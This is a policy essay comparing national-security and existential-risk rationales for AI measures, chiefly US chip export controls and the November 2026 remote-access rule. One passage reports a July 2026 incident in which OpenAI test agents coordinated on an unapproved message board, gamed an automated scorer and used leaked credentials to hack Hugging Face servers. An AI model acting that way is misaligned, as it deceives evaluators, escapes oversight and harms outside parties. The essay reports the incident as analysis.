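# AI policy for national security and for existential risk: which measures serve both goals, and where the two diverge

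## What does each framing try to protect, and when does one measure serve both?

Calls to restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually rest on one of two arguments. The first aims to protect a particular state from rival governments that could use powerful AI to spy on, attack or overtake it. The second aims to protect humanity as a whole from an AI system that nobody can control, which might kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. People who start from either argument often back the same policies, including export controls, which require a government licence before advanced chips go to certain foreign buyers; rules that apply once a developer uses more than a set amount of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems; and public funding for AI safety research. They may disagree once someone has to specify who falls under a rule, how strict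 it is and when it ends.

The *national-security framing* is the view that AI policy should protect a particular state and its allies from adversaries and from loss of relative power. The *existential-risk framing* is the view that AI policy should reduce the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of human control, whoever causes it. Many people use both lines of argument.

### Relative power and human survival

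*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which scores AI policies against written rubrics, gives a narrow version of the first view. Its definition of national security covers protecting the United States from adversaries that use AI for espionage, cyberwarfare, disinformation and military advantage, as well as export controls, resilient supply chains and "maintaining U.S. leadership in the global AI race". Every threat it lists comes from a human adversary, and it does not include an AI system acting against its own developer's wishes.

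The interest in leadership has a familiar explanation in the theory of international relations. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give it in short form: no authority stands above states, help from others is uncertain, and so each state tries to preserve its power relative to the rest. (The three are an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI.)

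Suppose the best American models are a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. If both countries stop work for a year, their relative power doesn't change. If only the United States stops, it loses its lead, which is a serious loss of relative power. For someone concerned about extinction, the joint pause is a gain if researchers use the year to make AI safer. The American pause could be a gain or a loss, depending on how careful the Chinese developers are once they have caught up.

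The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, holds an uncompromising version of the second view. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses its public statement of the problem. MIRI argues that the governments or companies that first build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work, will gain strategic power only briefly. After that, the systems will hold the power, and if their goals conflict with human survival, everyone loses, including the builder's own citizens. MIRI therefore wants an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. On this view, success means that nobody, friend or enemy, has built such a system, and it matters little who was ahead at the time.

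MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), examines the opposite plan, in which a US national project races to superintelligence to win a decisive strategic advantage, meaning military superiority great enough to effectively take over the world. The agenda rejects this plan but considers it because some decision makers take it seriously. It also looks for ways a state could get ahead with less risk to everyone. One is to build AI workers that can replace human workers across the economy, which might bring a large economic advantage without advancing AI capabilities further. This leaves some room for a state to pursue power, as long as it does not do so through superintelligence.

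National security can be defined widely enough to include existential risk, but this doesn't remove the conflict between the two framings. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop of about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa in March 2025, hosted by a Canadian think tank and the government's Privy Council Office. It defines national security to include the safety of a state's citizens, economy and institutions, which covers human extinction. It recommends that governments prevent any actor anywhere from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, until a legitimate process has judged the global risk tolerable. MIRI could endorse most of that recommendation. But the wider definition only adds citizens' survival to the things a state protects, which still include relative power, so an official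 may still have to choose between a longer lead and a safer world.

### Three hazards

The same three dangers recur in the sources on both sides. A rival state may gain power through AI. People may misuse an AI system to harm others deliberately, and the concern here is mostly about terrorists and other non-state groups. Developers may lose control of an AI system, so that it does harm against the intentions of those who built or run it.

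Arguments from national security tend to start with rival states, then turn to rogue actors and finally to uncontrolled AI. Hendrycks and colleagues follow this order, and Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, nearly does. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, was testifying to a US Senate subcommittee. He began with a sudden "wonder weapon", for instance an AI that finds flaws in enemy networks well enough to allow a crippling first cyber strike, and went on to slower shifts in the balance of military power. He then turned to AI that coaches non-experts in making weapons, AI that acts as an independent player in the world, and the instability that the AI race itself could bring.

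The order in which concerns are presented proves little about their relative weight. Mitre's advice is better evidence. He asked the government to understand the technology, look for military uses of it (including possible routes to a wonder weapon), and prepare for contingencies. Those contingencies include both loss of control and a scenario in which China gets ahead.

Under the existential-risk framing, loss of control comes first because it is the most direct route to extinction. A rival's gain in power matters mainly if it leads to a great war or a permanent tyranny, and the tyrant's nationality makes no difference. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call for checks at three levels: on a chief executive and allies within a company, on a single leader or faction within a state, and on a single country among states. An American who accepts this list has to worry about American power as well, whereas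 under the national-security framing, more power for one's own state is the goal.

The two framings overlap most on misuse. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, all nations, including rivals, have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. A terrorist attack with an engineered pathogen would be a disaster for the state it hits, and it is one of the few ways non-state groups might kill people on a global scale. No government loses its lead over another by helping to prevent such an attack.

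Even so, the overlap is incomplete. A gang that shuts down a port with AI-written malware threatens national security but not human survival. The definition of a rogue actor is also partly political, since Hendrycks and colleagues include "small pariah states" alongside terrorist groups. Governments also usually want their own agencies to keep the cyber tools they deny to everyone else, and people worried about extinction may see that exception as the most dangerous part of the arrangement.

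Loss of control was for a long time the hazard with the least evidence outside theory, but a real, if limited, case occurred in July 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running AI agents (systems that carry out long computer tasks on their own) on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. It had tried to isolate the agents from one another and had given them no internet access. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* summarises the later findings of two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, where they exchanged some 70,000 messages and files and worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer. On 10 July one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, exposed on the internet and passed them on. Another agent used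 them to run its own code on several of the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

OpenAI wrote that without proper safeguards agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". In the reviewers' account, no foreign government or malicious user was involved, so an export control against China would have made no difference. But the incident was also far from a permanent loss of human control. The agents were in a hacking test, so their skill at hacking was no surprise, and a security specialist quoted by TechCentral.ie said the trigger was roughly 200 evaluation tasks that were impossible to complete. The outside review is limited in what it can settle because OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced stricter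 test environments, less internet access, closer monitoring of the agents' written reasoning and a quicker pause when alarms go off. These remedies all bind the developer itself, whatever country it is based in.

### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, drew a similar contrast in 2021. His Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* supposes that this century will bring AI able to automate scientific and technological progress. In what he calls the "competition" frame, the main question is which government or company develops it first. In the "caution" frame, the main question is how and when anyone develops it, and many of the worst outcomes come from rushing. He ranks AI with goals of its own as the worst outcome, followed by a world in which well-armed coalitions race to outgrow each other.

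The competition and caution frames recommend different actions, some of which cancel each other out. Someone in the competition frame might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up a laboratory whose leaders seem wise. Someone in the caution frame would discourage governments and investors from putting large sums into AI research, and urge laboratories to think hard before they publish or scale up their work. In foreign policy, competition often goes with an adversarial stance, while caution favours trust between the major powers, perhaps through an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists work to reduce the risk of war. A grant that speeds up a responsible American laboratory creates a conflict between the frames whatever its size, because it improves the odds that the right people build advanced AI first but leaves everyone less time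 to learn how to control it.

The labels are less tidy in practice, as Karnofsky admits. A cautious person may want one country to hurry now so that it gains a lead big enough to slow down later, though whether leads work that way is disputed. His competition frame also has a different ultimate goal from the national-security framing. He asks which winner would be best for the world in the long run, while a defence official is supposed to want their own state to win regardless. The two framings can lead to identical policies for years before this difference matters.

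Much of the disagreement depends on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to build AI systems that don't end up pursuing objectives at odds with human ones. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI first will probably be able to use it as they like, so who builds it matters most. If it is very hard, a developer who rushes to build it first will be harmed along with everyone else. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment failures would drastically reduce the value of the future below 5%, others above 95%, and the rest fell in between. The survey shows that people who work full-time on the problem disagree about the question that decides between the two frames, though it cannot establish which answer is right.

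Karnofsky expected most people to overrate competition, partly because beating the bad guys is more exciting and lucrative than avoiding a shared accident. He still gave serious weight to both frames, as do many others. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, want their own side to stay competitive, but they warn in the same strategy that a state that loses control of its AI while rushing for superiority endangers all states.

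Others accept neither framing. Oldenburg and Papyshev examine the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute. Andreessen's 2023 manifesto presents technology as the answer to every material problem and regulation as an obstacle, while the institute wants attention on surveillance, biased systems and exploited labour. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text per group, so this is a sketch of each position. Andreessen's camp partly shares the national security framing, since they note that accelerationists also argue that regulation threatens geopolitical advantage. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a further group that considers current AI overhyped and worries more about fraud, wasted capital and distracted policymakers. For all these critics, agreement between the two framings is no reason to support a measure,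 because both could be wrong about the danger.

### Four points to check

A *convergent measure* is a policy that advances both goals in the same design. Terms like "export controls" and "safety research" could each cover many different laws, so no one can judge whether a measure is convergent until its design is specified. Four details of that design matter most.

| Point | Question | How the two framings may differ |
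|---|---|---|
| Target | Who has to comply? | Rivals and those who supply them, or everyone, including the state's own developers |
| Strength | How much does the measure restrict? | Enough to keep a lead, or enough to make the danger small |
| Criterion | What brings someone under it? | Nationality, or what the system can do |
| End point | When does it lapse? | When the rival is no longer a threat, or when the technology is no longer one |

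Existing rules often leave these matters unclear. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI security policy has never settled on a lasting definition of the harm it is supposed to prevent, and uses compute and chip performance as a proxy. According to the paper, this proxy misses some of the harm because people can build software for targeting or cyber operations on less restricted hardware with good algorithms and well-chosen data. A vague definition makes coalitions easier to build, because each supporter can assume the text addresses their own fear. The disagreement surfaces later, when an official has to decide whether to grant a licence.

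FAS proposes a different checklist of five questions for policymakers: who or what a proposal treats as the relevant actor, what evidence and analogies it relies on, which risk or opportunity it concerns, what evidence would count for or against it, and whether that evidence will arrive in time. These questions are useful for finding out why two people disagree about AI, but less useful for finding out whether they could still vote for the same bill.

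Some of the four points matter more than others. If the two sides disagree only about how strong a measure should be, the weaker version may still help both, and they can pass it and keep arguing. Disagreement about what the measure should cover is a bigger problem, because a rule that exempts the state's own laboratories leaves out much of what worries the existential-risk side. A measure cannot serve both goals when the design that helps one sets back the other, as with the grant to the fast and responsible laboratory.

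Screening of DNA orders is a good practice case because it involves neither chips nor AI models. Under screening, companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and refuse dangerous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a model for safeguards at AI companies, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention limits on access to bio-synthesis tools among useful defences. Two legislators might draft a screening law, one thinking only about hostile states and their proxies, the other only about extinction.

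- **Target.** The first legislator would concentrate on foreign customers and exempt the country's own defence laboratories. The second would cover every customer and press for the same rule abroad, because a buyer whom one company turns away can try another, and a pathogen does not stop at borders.
- **Strength.** A list of known pathogens may satisfy the first, who also has a domestic biotechnology industry to protect. The second might want companies to hold up unfamiliar sequences that look dangerous, and would accept slower research as the price.
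- **Criterion.** For the first legislator the customer's identity and connections are decisive. For the second it is what the ordered sequence could do.
- **End point.** The first could let the law lapse once relations improve or vaccines protect the population. The second would keep it for as long as anyone could start a global pandemic with an order of this kind, which may be forever.

The drafts differ on all four points, but both legislators could still vote for a law with no expiry date that requires every company to check every order against a list of known pathogens. The first legislator would give up very little, since terrorists may also live in the country and the check would not weaken the country. The second would get less than they wanted, but the danger would fall. They would keep fighting over the exemption for defence laboratories, where a leak would be as deadly as one from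 anywhere else.

Screening is an easy case because a government that blocks a terrorist's order gives up nothing it wants for itself. Chips and frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) are harder cases because they could do the harm but are also a source of the economic and military power that states compete for.

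## Do export controls on AI chips reduce existential risk as well as protect a national lead?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, citing national security. Many people who worry mainly about extinction also support the restrictions, hoping that American developers will have less reason to rush if Chinese developers are further behind. That argument has more steps than the national-security one, and any of them could fail.

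### How the controls grew

Only a handful of companies can supply the best AI chips. Nvidia and a few other American firms design them, factories in Taiwan make most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines. The US export rules of October 2022 covered finished chips above a performance threshold, the software for designing them, the machines for making them, and the components of those machines. The United States had already blocked sales of such chips to the Chinese military. Because officials could not reliably tell military buyers from civilian ones, the new rules applied to all of China, and officials would deny licence applications by default. The controls reach chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which gives the United States authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

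The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, tightened the rules in October 2023. BIS said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Further rules in December 2024 covered high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says these were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. That is a wider goal than keeping chips out of weapons, and closer to what someone worried about extinction might want.

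Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and extended licensing worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In April 2025 officials also halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits for China. They reversed that decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

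Throughout this period, a Chinese company could rent the chips it was not allowed to buy. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that takes AI risk seriously, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025. They had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips there. Sending the training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, and planned to fly home with a trained model.

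### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule on this kind of remote access, meaning a rule that takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It came into force on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule.

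An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of 750.

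This is a low threshold for a rule about frontier AI. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Companies can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work as a unified whole. An operator that starts renting to a restricted customer after the chips arrive needs its own authorisation. If a data centre's operator cannot or will not identify its customers, the exporter has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping.

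Data centres that already served restricted customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports (National Law Review, 2026). The rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer is not restricted, and it formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on model weights.

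The rule still has several gaps. It requires no licence if a data centre's computing serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks the next video in an app. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that the operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If the exception is read generously, it could therefore exempt a large share of the rented chips. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and it gives no criteria for granting licences. Its legal basis is uncertain too. BIS used to advise that its export regulations didn't cover selling computing capacity as a service, and it had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such sales, which Congress has not passed.

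### H200 sales and the bills in Congress

The most powerful chip that Nvidia may sell to China is the H200. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved customers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory there must test the chips, and the chips incur a 25% tariff as they pass through the country.

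In July a senior Commerce official said the quantity of H200s shipped to China was very small (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's product family in the quarter to 25 October, but Beijing was restricting imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. When Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong (Republic World, *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that he expected no change in policy (International Business Times, *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*). The US permission to export H200s therefore stands, but it has little effect for now.

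Congress may go further, with three bills likely to become law as part of the annual defence authorisation act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, agreed in early December 2026 to include them in the act's final text. Neither chamber had passed that text at the time.

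- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would block sales to China and other countries of concern of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access. An earlier version, which Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe, gave Congress 30 days to review and potentially block each export licence.
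- **The MATCH Act** concerns the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then impose controls on those countries' companies directly. Negotiators softened one provision, so companies would need permission to service restricted machines in China but would no longer face an outright ban.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require a way to track advanced chips after export.

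The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that, by November, the White House had worked on the text of these bills but had not endorsed them. Former congressman Tiahrt, one of the opponents, wants Congress to pass the defence act without provisions that would hurt the American chip industry (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026).

### Two reasons to refuse the same licence

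The national-security case for export controls is that AI is useful for weapons, cyberattacks and economic growth, the best AI needs very large amounts of compute, and the United States and its allies control most of the supply. David Feith, in testimony that the Hudson Institute published, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. By this reasoning, a control succeeds if it widens the gap, whatever American companies then do with their advantage. Some supporters also assume that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will dominate for generations, a belief that CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* attributes to strategic planners.

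Export controls could also reduce existential risk by giving American developers more time to make their models safe. Restricting chips should slow Chinese developers and push some of them away from the frontier. With fewer competitors close behind, American companies and officials could more easily delay a dangerous model until they understand it. This would reduce existential risk only if the delay led to better safety work and the controls didn't create a larger danger elsewhere.

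People in this camp doubted the argument from the beginning. One analysis from the week after the October 2022 announcement concluded that the net effect on existential risk was unclear. The open questions were whether the controls would hold China back for years or decades, whether they would make war more or less likely, and whether they would damage cooperation on other global dangers. Four years later, there is a good deal of evidence on the delay, some on cooperation and almost none on war.

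### How much the controls slow Chinese developers

The controls can deny China a substantial amount of compute because its AI still depends on American hardware. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, which would have added about as much compute as all the rented chips. BIS returned the applications without action.

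In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of the rented compute that the new rule stops would set back China's supply of frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half of it would cause a delay of five or six months. ChinaTalk treats the rule's reach as the largest unknown, since it depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many customers the rule misses.

A delay in compute produces a smaller delay in capability. 80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although compute alone would put them about 13 months behind. Much of the difference comes from *distillation*, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If the same ratio held in future, a six-month delay in compute would delay capability by about three months. This estimate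 is rough, because American companies are trying to stop distillation.

A developer that distills a stronger model can stay close behind it, but needs its own research and compute to get far ahead. If American companies slowed down, the models available to copy would improve more slowly too, and Chinese developers would have to make the rest of the progress themselves, with fewer chips. Even if the gap today is six months, China might therefore take considerably longer than that to overtake the United States during an American pause, provided the controls hold.

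Early reports are consistent with the prediction that the controls would slow China's AI development. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president told analysts the company would train its models more slowly and update them late. These statements came only a few weeks after the new rule, and a company short of chips may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the problem. The next generation of Chinese models will provide better evidence.

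### Fewer developers, but the leaders keep going

The controls seem likely to reduce the number of companies close behind the frontier. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and other income, but Hindustan Times reports that smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. Some of these laboratories may stall. For someone worried about extinction, that would be a gain, because each company able to build a dangerous system adds to the chance that something goes wrong. It could also mean fewer powerful models that anyone can download, since most Chinese developers publish their best ones.

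The leading developers, however, are American, and export controls do not restrict them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, belonged to OpenAI. Demand for chips also exceeds supply, so somebody else buys the chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China, and 80,000 Hours notes that the buyer is usually American. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive told investors the backlog of orders was large enough for the November rule to have no effect on total revenue. The world still produces the same number of chips, and more of them go to the companies that are already ahead.

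Even if American companies bought every chip that export controls kept from China, their compute would grow only slightly. Suppose the United States has six times as much compute as Chinese firms. If the controls took away half of China's share and all of those chips went to American buyers, American compute would rise by about 8%, while China's would fall by 50%. Someone who thinks the race itself makes companies careless should accept that result. But if the danger lies mostly in how fast the leading companies move, the controls don't reduce it and may make it slightly worse.

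### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

The most detailed recent attempt to compare policies is Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which the research firm published on 2 December 2026. Its measure is the amount of compute installed in the United States divided by the total compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. (80,000 Hours puts the present American advantage much higher, at about 16 times, so the trend may be more reliable than the level.)

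| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production disappoints | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional: Chinese firms rent American compute through large American cloud companies | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict: enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and no more H200 licences | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Rhodium Group estimates a 6x gap in 2027 without the stricter measures, so strict enforcement would double it. Both scenarios assume that the government closes the unofficial routes, smuggling and unregulated rental. The transactional scenario would replace them with a supervised channel, in the hope that dependence on American cloud companies gives Washington some leverage. Rhodium Group thinks an inconsistent mix of the two is more likely than either in its pure form, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House keep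 the government from committing.

Strict enforcement looks most valuable in the next few years. By 2030 China's own factories matter as much as American policy, since strict controls with strong Chinese production give the same 5x as the transactional policy with weak production. The choice of policy therefore depends on when the dangerous period begins. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think its full form, without human involvement, could give the leader a decisive advantage and may be months away. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others see it as another step in ordinary progress.

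Rhodium Group also explains more explicitly than most how export controls could make caution possible. On this argument, if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to justify domestic limits on the speed of AI development, the United States can adopt those limits only if China slows down too. Controls are then a condition for caution, at least for people who would never accept a Chinese lead. But a 12-fold advantage would also let American companies go faster, and export rules don't determine which they choose. The next section examines whether anyone uses a lead to improve safety.

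### Would controls make China self-sufficient?

Daniel Castro, who heads a technology think tank with some corporate funding, argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (2026) that the controls have helped the rival they were meant to hold back. He sees Huawei as the main beneficiary, because Chinese companies that once preferred Nvidia could no longer count on its chips, so they turned to domestic ones and started to build software around them. Castro accepts that the controls cause delays, but thinks a delay followed by a stronger competitor is not a success.

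China's chip industry is still far from catching up. Chris McGuire, a former American official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, argues that chip quality multiplied by quantity matters most, and that Huawei is probably stuck with an older manufacturing process. Memory is another bottleneck. Hindustan Times reports that only about a fifth of the Chinese company CXMT's output of one type of high-bandwidth memory is usable. Efficient software doesn't remove the problem, because frontier developers need large amounts of compute as well as clever algorithms, according to an expert in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*.

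When Washington allowed sales of H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect domestic producers, which weakens the claim that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. China is pursuing self-reliance whether or not the US permits sales, although earlier controls probably strengthened that push.

Even if strict controls turn a weak Chinese chip industry into a strong one by 2030, while a transactional policy would have left it weak, Rhodium's numbers put the 2030 gap at 5x under either policy. Strict enforcement still gives a much larger gap in 2027. On these figures, the self-reliance objection doesn't show that controls are harmful before 2030, but it is stronger for later years. An issue brief by ICLE, a law and economics centre, reports the view that if major advances take ten years or more, China will probably have its own chip industry by then, and the controls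 will mostly have cost American firms revenue. This is a serious concern for anyone who expects dangerous AI in the late 2030s, because by then the United States might have neither a large advantage nor any leverage over China's chip supply.

### Smuggling

Evasion makes export controls weaker than they look on paper. Hindustan Times cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that smuggled chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute. 80,000 Hours reports that in one case smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on top chips with those of an invented brand. ChinaTalk describes a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Brokers may also find new countries to rent in, such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

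Enforcement can still make a large difference. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require permits for exporting AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. This suggests that pressure on one transit country can close a large channel, although traders could have sent the chips by another route.

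Evasion of export controls adds to existential risk by hiding compute as well as supplying it. The operator of a rented cluster in Johor could report what it is doing or switch it off, but a smuggled cluster in an unmarked building has neither safeguard. A control that cuts visible rental a lot and increases smuggling a little probably still reduces the danger. If most of the compute moves to smuggled clusters, however, outsiders can no longer monitor it and gain little time. Rhodium's transactional scenario therefore looks safer than its compute gap implies, because American cloud companies could monitor the largest jobs, provided they were willing to do so and to turn away paying customers.

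### Taiwan and the risk of war

A war between the United States and China could kill more people than any plausible AI accident so far, and it is most likely to start over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. As long as Chinese companies depend on Taiwanese factories, an invasion that damages those factories hurts China too. Export controls weaken this deterrent because China loses less from a halt in supply if it already cannot buy the chips. The November rule weakens it further. ChinaTalk cites press reports that TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, and Samsung of South Korea have begun to pause some shipments to Chinese customers.

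According to the 2022 analysis, controls could also lower the risk of war. Historians of great-power conflict worry about the moment when a rising state overtakes an established one, and controls might postpone that moment. China also has reasons unrelated to chips to want or avoid a war over Taiwan.

Nobody has measured how much the controls change the chance of war, and four years without an invasion are weak evidence because the chance in any single year was probably small. This uncertainty is the weakest point in the existential-risk case for the controls. A small rise in the probability of nuclear war could outweigh the benefit of a few extra months for safety research, and the estimates needed to compare the two are close to guesses. Supporters of the national-security argument face the same uncertainty, but many of them also think a larger American lead would help deter an attack.

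### Trust between governments

The controls also give Beijing reason to believe that Washington wants to keep China weak, and to suspect that later AI safety proposals serve the same purpose. Commentators raised this concern within days of the 2022 rules, and some added that the rules might push China to invest more in AI. After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

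Diplomacy has continued despite the controls. Days after the rule came out, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to Bessent's account in International Business Times, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The summit produced few other concrete results, and no one can know whether it would have achieved more without the controls. Still, the meeting is evidence against the stronger claim that chip controls and AI safety talks cannot coexist.

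Washington's handling of the controls may do more damage than the controls themselves. An official who calls a chip a threat to national security in April and approves its sale in July will struggle to convince anyone that the danger is real. Trump described the H200 arrangement as giving the United States 25% of the chips' dollar value (quoted in Esposito and Sergi), so a Chinese negotiator could reasonably conclude that the restrictions are about money.

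### Rivals only, or every large buyer?

The November rule applies to companies from particular countries. A French or Japanese company can assemble a cluster far larger than 760 H100s without triggering the remote access restriction, so long as it doesn't serve restricted customers above the threshold. An American company in Malaysia needs no licence under the new five-country requirement if its supplier reports the shipment. These distinctions make sense if the concern is what China might do, but the owner's nationality has little bearing on the risk that nobody can control the resulting system.

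The Diffusion Rule came closer to a general limit. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) inferred that the rule aimed partly to concentrate the compute for training large frontier models in the United States and trusted partner countries. This would have reduced the number of places where a frontier developer could emerge, including countries friendly to the United States. The rule also caused resentment among countries in the middle tier. Harithas (2025), at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that a bloc of them might pursue its own path instead of choosing between the American and Chinese camps. The rule still left the largest American developers free to grow. A control designed only to prevent extinction would need to apply the same threshold to them, which is a matter of domestic regulation more than of exports.

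The November rule requires monthly reports on shipments to American-owned buyers in the five countries, and this requirement could serve both goals as it stands. The reports must name the end users and give the quantity and processing performance of the chips. BIS wants this information to catch diversion to China, but a government that later decided to limit dangerous training runs by anyone would need much the same records. Extending the reports to every large buyer would cost far less than a worldwide licensing system, though companies would object to revealing their plans.

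What a government should accept in return for relaxing the controls also depends on which goal it is pursuing. If it is protecting its lead, selling an older chip can be sensible when the revenue strengthens its own industry or the buyer becomes dependent. Opponents of the H200 deal, such as Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, think it was a mistake because the chips would help China's military, but they and the White House are weighing the same things. If the goal is to reduce the chance of extinction, a tariff does nothing to help, and the government should consider relaxing the controls only in return for restraint by China that others can check, perhaps as part of a deal in which the United States also restrains itself.

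The two camps could disagree again even after winning a measure they both support, such as the AI OVERWATCH Act. Its export ban on Blackwell-class chips lasts at least 18 months. Nvidia is already selling a more powerful generation, so by the time the ban can lapse, someone who cares about the American lead may be willing to allow exports of the older chips, even though they would be just as capable of training a dangerous model as they are today.

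## Does a national lead buy time for safety or feed the race?

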